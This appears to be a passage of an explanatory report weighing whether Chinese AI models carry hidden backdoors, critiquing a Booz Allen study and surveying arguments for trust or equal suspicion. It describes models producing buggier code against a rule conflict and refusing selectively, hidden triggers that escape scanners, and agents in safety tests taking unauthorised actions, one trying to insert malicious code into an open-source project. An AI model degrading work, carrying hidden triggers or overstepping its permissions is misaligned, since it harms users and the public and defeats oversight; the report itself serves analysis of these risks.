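The samples were also small. The models refused so many requests that only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs counted in the appendix received a vulnerability score. If these were spread evenly over the five models and 27 prompts, each combination would have fewer than eight scores. The appendix gives no margins of error, so the increases of 5% and 20% could be due to chance. The 130% increase is harder to attribute to chance but needs independent replication.

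Booz Allen used a better control when it examined refusals. It wrote 20 requests for American government software on subjects such as Chinese hacking, with matching versions about Russia. Booz Allen writes in its appendix that the Chinese models refused the China version "in all cases" and complied with the Russia version. But no model's average refusal rate exceeds 80% in the accompanying chart, so "in all cases" must be too strong. The selective refusals still fit the content rules Chinese developers must follow in China.

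Some models display their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning suggests an innocent explanation for some of the bad code. In response to a request for missile-tracking software, MiniMax's reasoning cited a rule against helping with military systems, but the model wrote the program anyway, with more bugs than usual. A conflict between a model's rules and its instructions could produce worse code without anyone planning it. A developer could also have intended the worse code, and the reasoning does not show which explanation is correct.

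Booz Allen conceded that it had no proof of intent and had not seen the models insert backdoors, but it still recommended banning "untrusted" models from government and critical infrastructure. The company earns much of its money from American defence and intelligence agencies, and it uses the same report to promote its ability to test foreign models. These interests are a reason for others to repeat the study, but they don't make its results false.

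Claude is also only one American model, and its lower score does not show how GPT or Gemini would behave. A fair test of the opposite suspicion would compare code that several American models write for a Chinese ministry, an Iranian company or a German manufacturer with code they write for a neutral customer.

### No publicly documented case by August 2026

Zhou (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley is divided over China’s powerful, cheap AI models*, reported in Rest of World that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model. Corso also told Nikkei Asia that he knew of no documented case. Drecksler (2026), in *No security backdoor has been publicly documented*, pointed out that American officials nevertheless cited backdoors as a reason to restrict these models.

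The lack of a known case is some evidence that the main Chinese models have no backdoor, since anyone can download them and American officials and security companies would have much to gain from finding one. But Microsoft's scanner missed several planted triggers even in small models, and the leading Chinese models are far larger. A backdoor that responds to one unusual phrase could escape ordinary testing for years.

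Zhou's finding does not cover American models, but there is likewise no public evidence that an American agency has secretly altered the weights of a model the public uses. This lack of evidence is about as informative for OpenAI's open-weight models as it is for Qwen. It is less informative for hosted models such as Claude, because outsiders cannot inspect the weights and could easily miss a change that affected only a few customers.

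### Who argues for trusting American models more?

In the Washington Examiner article, Jake Sotiriadis, a retired American intelligence officer, accepts that nobody has proved that Chinese models contain deliberate backdoors. But experiments have shown that a model can still hide harmful behaviour after safety training, and he thinks this possibility alone is a serious risk for a government or a power company. He argues that if tests cannot show whether a model has a backdoor, the buyer has to judge the developer and the state that has power over it. In his view, a state that uses technology to censor and watch its own citizens is a poor choice to trust, whereas the United States can offer transparency and the rule of law.

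Sotiriadis also argues that customers who run a Chinese model on their own servers would still depend on "Beijing's training choices" and on flaws they cannot see. Booz Allen adds that American suppliers are easier to hold accountable, and that a ban would only mirror China's own rules, which keep American frontier models out of the country.

This argument is strong for an American agency, which has little to fear from its own government, but weaker for a foreign customer, who cannot rely on American law as much. Sotiriadis acknowledges that the order over Anthropic's Fable 5 made American technology look unreliable. But he treats this as a danger to supply and does not discuss whether the American government might spy through a model or alter it.

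### Who argues for equal suspicion?

Eugene Lee, a Hong Kong AI engineer, told Nikkei Asia that closed models are black boxes by nature because outsiders cannot see the training data, the safety methods or whether a backdoor exists. The American government similarly conceded in Judge Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Lee's point applies partly to Chinese models, because DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, also keep their training data secret. But they publish weights that a customer can test and keep unchanged.

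Some companies already act on this view. Pierre Baque, whose company Neural Concept sells AI design software to manufacturers, said many firms in Europe and the United States use Chinese open-weight models because they do not want to send critical data to Anthropic or OpenAI. "The Chinese cannot spy on you through a model that you host," he said. Kyle Miller of Georgetown University agreed that a model running on the customer's own infrastructure cannot send data to Beijing.

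That is right for a model with no connection to the outside world. But if the model can send email, browse the web or run programs, a hidden trigger could make it send files to an attacker. The customer can prevent this by restricting the model's tools and network access, which would be sensible with an American model too.

Another argument is that focusing on a model's country of origin distracts from what the model does. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) observed that Washington and Beijing had spent a week in July arguing about whose models people should use, while the most important news was about what a model had done. In August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had together taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during safety tests. In the worst case, an agent tried to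 add malicious code to an open-source project. These actions show that a model from a trusted country can be dangerous, but they are not evidence that the American government tampers with models, because no state had planted the behaviour.

Fedasiuk takes a position between the two camps. He thinks that the difficulty of inspecting a model "is not about China, but about AI as a technology", and he would require basic safety tests for any model that American cloud companies distribute. He also thinks that federal contractors and others who handle sensitive government information should not use models that process it in hostile countries. He opposes a general ban on Chinese models because he thinks it would be unenforceable and would harm American developers. His proposal would address the risk that a government forces a company to hand over its logs better than the risk that someone plants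 a hidden trigger in a model. He acknowledges that no certificate can guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of backdoors.
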